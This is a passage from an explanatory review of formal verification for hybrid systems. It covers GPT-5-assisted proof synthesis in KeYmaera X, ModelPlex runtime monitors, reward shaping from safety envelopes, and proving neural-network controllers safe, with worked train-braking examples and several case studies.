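Another way around the bottleneck is to have a language model guess the difficult formulas and then check them. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) does this with OpenAI's GPT-5. Its five case studies are a predator–prey system, a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, the coolant system of a nuclear power plant and an electrical oscillator. An expert had needed three days to prove the coolant case by hand.

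They first built a pipeline that only writes proofs. GPT-5 analyses the game and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. The pipeline proved all five cases, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation proved. When GPT-5 received a complete list of its earlier attempts and their outcomes instead of these summaries, it proved only two. Each case had a budget of eight runs and $24, and the actual cost was about $6 to $16.

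The user supplies the game and describes the desired strategy in ordinary language, and the synthesis pipeline computes a subvalue map. (Kabra, Mitsch and colleagues examine whether a language model can also write the physical model in a separate 2025 paper, *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*) The pipeline works backwards, calculating the easy formulas itself and using GPT-5 to guess those for loops, continuous motion and choices. Z3 or KeYmaera X checks every guess, so a wrong one wastes time and money but cannot make the envelope unsafe. When a check fails, GPT-5 decides whether to look for a better proof or go back and replace an earlier guess.

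With four runs and a total of 10 dollars per case, the results were as follows:

| Method | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The game-based method from 2025 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5 without the proof-writing pipeline or the choice of where to go back | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5 without the initial analysis and planning | 3 of 5, one with a different strategy from the one requested |
| Full pipeline | 4 of 5 |

The case that failed was probably the coolant system, because it was the only one that used the whole $10. The others cost between $0.70 and $5.50 and took 6 to 41 minutes.

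The predator–prey case shows what GPT-5 contributes. A forest department wants to keep the prey population x and the predator population y above certain minimums. It can add animals, but it doesn't know how long it will have to wait for its next opportunity. Between opportunities, the populations follow

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy,

where a, b, d and g are positive constants. Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If the department adds just enough animals to reach these values, the populations stay there however long the wait is. The strategy works if neither population is already too large and if both target values are at least the required minimums. The pipeline found exactly these conditions when asked for a strategy that reaches the balance point as soon as possible.

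The resulting envelope is safe but not permissive. It specifies exactly how many animals of each species the department must add, even where other numbers would also keep both populations above their minimums. CESAR is designed to find the most permissive envelope it can, whereas this pipeline is designed to find one that carries out the strategy the user described.

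## What can a verified envelope guarantee about a learned controller?

A learned controller can choose among the actions an envelope allows. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out actions and a training algorithm adjusts it to increase the numerical reward it receives. The result may drive more smoothly or use less energy than a hand-written program, but nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will do in a situation it didn't encounter in training.

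Mitsch (2024) argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that safety depends on more than the network. Suppose the train's network chooses full acceleration at 20 metres per second with 240 metres left. The same choice is safe if the next decision comes within 1 second, but unsafe if it may take 2 seconds.

Open-loop tools analyse the network by itself. They can handle large networks but ignore the physics. Closed-loop tools analyse the network and its environment together, usually by calculating which states the system could reach. To be safe, they overestimate this set. Mitsch writes that in practice the overestimates limit the guarantees to "at most seconds", which is too short for a flight of several hours. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) verifies trained controllers over time horizons up to ten times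 longer than earlier methods could, but its proofs also stop at a fixed time.

### Mitsch's framework

Mitsch proposes using a theorem prover to reason about the physics, with an envelope in place of the network, and a separate step to make sure the network's decisions stay inside the envelope.

The engineer begins with an incomplete specification. It may list actions but not when they are safe, or situations but not what the controller does in them. CESAR fills the first gap by computing when a controller may take each action. For an existing network, an explanation tool such as Fanoos, which Mitsch developed with David Bayani, can fill either gap, but it describes what the network does, whether or not that is safe. KeYmaera X then checks the completed specification. If the proof fails, the counterexamples indicate where to retrain the network or where a safeguard has to take over.

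The finished envelope can check decisions during operation, supply part of the reward during training, and serve as the standard for verifying the trained network. Mitsch's paper is a short sketch without its own experiments, so the evidence comes from separate studies of each use.

### Checking each decision

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer described in 2016, turns a verified model into a runtime monitor. The safety proof covers every step the model allows, so the monitor only has to check that the controller's latest step is one of them. For the train, braking always passes, and accelerating passes only if its guard is true. ModelPlex does the logical reasoning in advance, so the on-board computer only has to plug in numbers.

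Suppose the train from the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second with 220 metres left, and the network chooses to accelerate. The threshold is 261.5 metres, so the monitor rejects the choice and substitutes braking. Two seconds later, the train has 182 metres left and needs 162 to stop.

If the network makes a decision every 2 seconds and keeps choosing to accelerate, the monitor overrides it seven times in a row. By then the train has slowed to 6 metres per second with 38 metres left, just above the new threshold of 37.5 metres, so the monitor allows it to accelerate. The train stays safe throughout, although the network's poor choices delay it.

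This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how it was trained. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used that fact to make training itself safe. In their method, justified speculative control, the learning algorithm may try only actions that pass the monitor. They proved that, with any learning algorithm, the system stays safe during and after training as long as the environment behaves like the model. In preliminary experiments with a simple cruise-control model, the restricted learner also found safe strategies faster than the unrestricted one.

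A monitor is software, so a bug in it could invalidate the safety guarantee. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extends that guarantee to the machine code that runs on the robot. Its monitor works with unverified controllers and route plans.

### Turning the envelope into a reward

A monitor that constantly intervenes keeps the system safe but makes it perform badly, as the seven rejected decisions suggest. Mitsch calls extensive interference undesirable and proposes using the envelope in training too, so that the network needs less correction.

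Qian and Mitsch (2023), in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the monitor's yes-or-no result with a margin. The train exceeds the threshold for accelerating by 38.5 metres when it has 300 metres left, and falls short by 41.5 metres when it has 220 left. The overall margin is the smallest one when all conditions must hold, and the largest when any one is enough. If it is positive, the monitor accepts the action, and if it is negative, the monitor rejects it. Because the monitor accounts for what can happen after an action, the network receives its penalty when it makes the bad decision, long before the train passes its limit.

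The raw margin can mislead, however, because the rule picks the larger of two numbers even when one is a distance and the other an acceleration. For the train at 220 metres, the distance margin is −41.5. But the monitor would also accept braking, and the chosen acceleration differs from braking by only 1.5 metres per second squared, so the rule gives −1.5. Qian and Mitsch therefore let the designer rescale individual parts of the margin without changing their signs. A network rewarded for large safety margins may also become too conservative to make progress, so their basic method applies the margin only as a penalty when the monitor rejects an action.

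They tested the idea in a driving simulation with successive speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and 50 kilometres per hour. They adapted the envelope from Platzer and Quesel's train model and used its margin to replace the speeding penalty in the simulation's hand-designed reward. Training with the new reward levelled off after 1,250 rounds, compared with 3,000 for the original. The two runs used different learning rates, though, so the new reward may not fully explain the difference.

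Some of the trained networks stayed below every limit, by a wider margin than the one trained on the original reward, but others drove too fast when the next limit was lower than the current one. In a second set-up, the researchers changed the model's inputs so that the car only had to meet each limit by the end of its zone. When the reward put extra weight on speed, the network learned to reach 80 at the end of the 80 zone, and then entered the 40 zone too fast. Networks trained on two other versions of the reward did not violate the monitor in this set-up.

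The envelope influences what a network learns, but the penalty is only one of several considerations, so it guarantees nothing. Qian and Mitsch recommend adding a monitor that blocks unsafe actions. They did not run their networks with one, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the shaped reward would reduce the monitor's interventions. They also warn that blocking unsafe actions during training can make a network less safe later, unless it learns how to return to safe states.

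### Verifying the network in advance

A network that always chooses actions inside the envelope would never trigger the monitor. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to prove this before anyone deploys the network. The property to check is

state in the invariant → the network's output passes the monitor.

For the train, this means that wherever it can still stop, the network accelerates only if the guard allows it. The formula does not model the train's motion because the envelope's proof already covers it. If the property holds for every input, the envelope's guarantee also applies to the network, for journeys of any length.

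Fast network-checking tools accept only linear conditions, but the guard contains v². The researchers' algorithm, Mosaic, encloses each curved boundary between straight lines, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to an existing tool. The tool may then report violations that exist only because of the approximation. Because the networks are piecewise linear, each one is a linear function within a small enough region. An exact solver can then check whether a reported violation is real, so Mosaic reports a network as unsafe if and only if it is unsafe.

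Three case studies show what the method can do.

In the cruise control example, a car follows another that moves at constant speed. A network with four layers of 64 units chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs. The tool listed all the unsafe regions, so the researchers could retrain the network by starting about 13% of its practice runs there. After two rounds of retraining, the tool took 124 seconds to certify the network everywhere except at very small distances (below 0.08 on a scale up to 100), where an emergency-braking fallback can take over.

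They also tested four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the same states. Only one proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. This supports Mitsch's remark about short durations, although the comparison is somewhat lopsided because the closed-loop tools had to analyse the car's motion themselves, whereas the new method started from an envelope with a finished proof.

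The networks for aircraft collision avoidance advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. The researchers checked eight cases, which differed in the advice the pilot had already received. The networks were safe in two cases and unsafe in six, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs in each unsafe case. In one example, a network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close 6 seconds later. The two safe results apply only when the other aircraft is flying level. When it was not flying level, a less exhaustive search found unsafe advice in both cases.

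After 1.4 million training steps, a network steered a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind for 30,000 steps without a crash. The researchers expected the safety proof to succeed, or nearly so, but they found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Training and testing had both used random gusts, and the dangerous sequences were so rare that they never came up. This is the study's best argument for verification, because ordinary testing had revealed no problem.

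The largest networks in these studies had 270 units, which is enough for some control tasks but tiny by modern AI standards. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe over an unlimited time.

### When the envelope and the network disagree

Some learning methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well each action will turn out. These predictions are in effect the learned system's estimate of risk, and one can compare them with the envelope.

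Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, worked on an off-road vehicle for the US Army that has to reach a series of points with a given heading and speed. They proved that from every state in their safe region, some action keeps the vehicle in the region until it reaches the next point. They used the formal conditions both to inform training and as a monitor. Mitsch reports that the study also compared these conditions with a critic's predictions, but only informally.

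When the critic and the envelope disagree, either the critic is too optimistic or the envelope is too cautious, and Mitsch lists telling these apart as an open challenge. Both happen, and Kopylov and colleagues had to relax their own first safety condition because it was too conservative in practice. CESAR's labels could help. An optimal envelope cannot be too cautious about the actions it covers, so a critic that rates a forbidden action as safe must be wrong about the model. If the envelope is only "sound", like the parachute's, the critic may be right.

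### When the model is wrong

Each of these guarantees assumes that the equations, parameters and measurements match reality. For example, if the train's speedometer shows 19 metres per second when the true speed is 20, the braking distance appears to be 180.5 metres when it is really 200.

The formal model of the off-road vehicle treats it as a point on flat ground that can change its steering instantly. The monitor worked well in a simulation that made similar simplifications, but Kopylov and colleagues concluded that they needed a formal model closer to the real vehicle.

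ModelPlex can also produce a monitor for the physics, which checks whether the observed motion agrees with the differential equations, but it can detect a mismatch only after the motion has happened. Suppose the rails are wet and the train brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1. The train is moving at 20 metres per second, 220 metres before its limit, when the controller brakes as the envelope requires. Two seconds later the train should be moving at 18 metres per second but is moving at 18.4, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm comes too late, because the train needed 250 metres to stop, and it comes to rest 30 metres past its limit.

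After an alarm, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer therefore let the learner choose any action and reward it for returning to conditions that the model describes. This reduced the number of unsafe states in their experiments, but it does not guarantee safety.

It is better to notice the problem earlier or allow for it in advance. Mitsch suggests comparing the safety margins seen in training with those in operation, since shrinking margins may reveal a difference before anything goes wrong. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a talk on joint work with Fulton, Platzer proposes learning with several models when one may be inaccurate. For the train, an engineer can use a pessimistic value for B. CESAR's formula works for any value, so this needs no new proof, but it makes the envelope stricter. With B = 0.8, the threshold for accelerating rises from 261.5 metres to about 317.

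### Does the envelope hold learning back?

Existing shielding methods block unsafe actions during learning. Mitsch also objects that they confine learning to options that engineers have designed and verified, so the network can never learn a better one. Part of his remedy is to synthesize the largest safe envelope.

CESAR can make the guards as permissive as possible, but only for the actions on the engineer's list. Suppose the train has 250 metres left. It is not allowed to accelerate, but it could safely coast for 2 seconds, since it would then have 210 metres left and need 200 to stop. If the list contains only accelerating and braking, the monitor rejects coasting however permissive the guards are, and the train has to brake.

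Envelopes that allow a continuous range of actions avoid this. The cruise-control envelope of Teuber and colleagues allows any acceleration between full braking and full power that meets a safety condition, and Mitsch's framework uses envelopes of the same form. CESAR's 2025 successor can synthesize envelopes in which the controller chooses a number.

The CESAR paper leaves open whether synthesized envelopes help in training. Kabra and colleagues mention monitoring and rewards as applications, but they tested no learned controller and named reinforcement learning as future work. Teuber and colleagues list CESAR as a possible source of envelopes, but they took their aircraft envelope from an earlier study by Jeannin and colleagues and adapted their airship envelope from earlier work on hybrid games.
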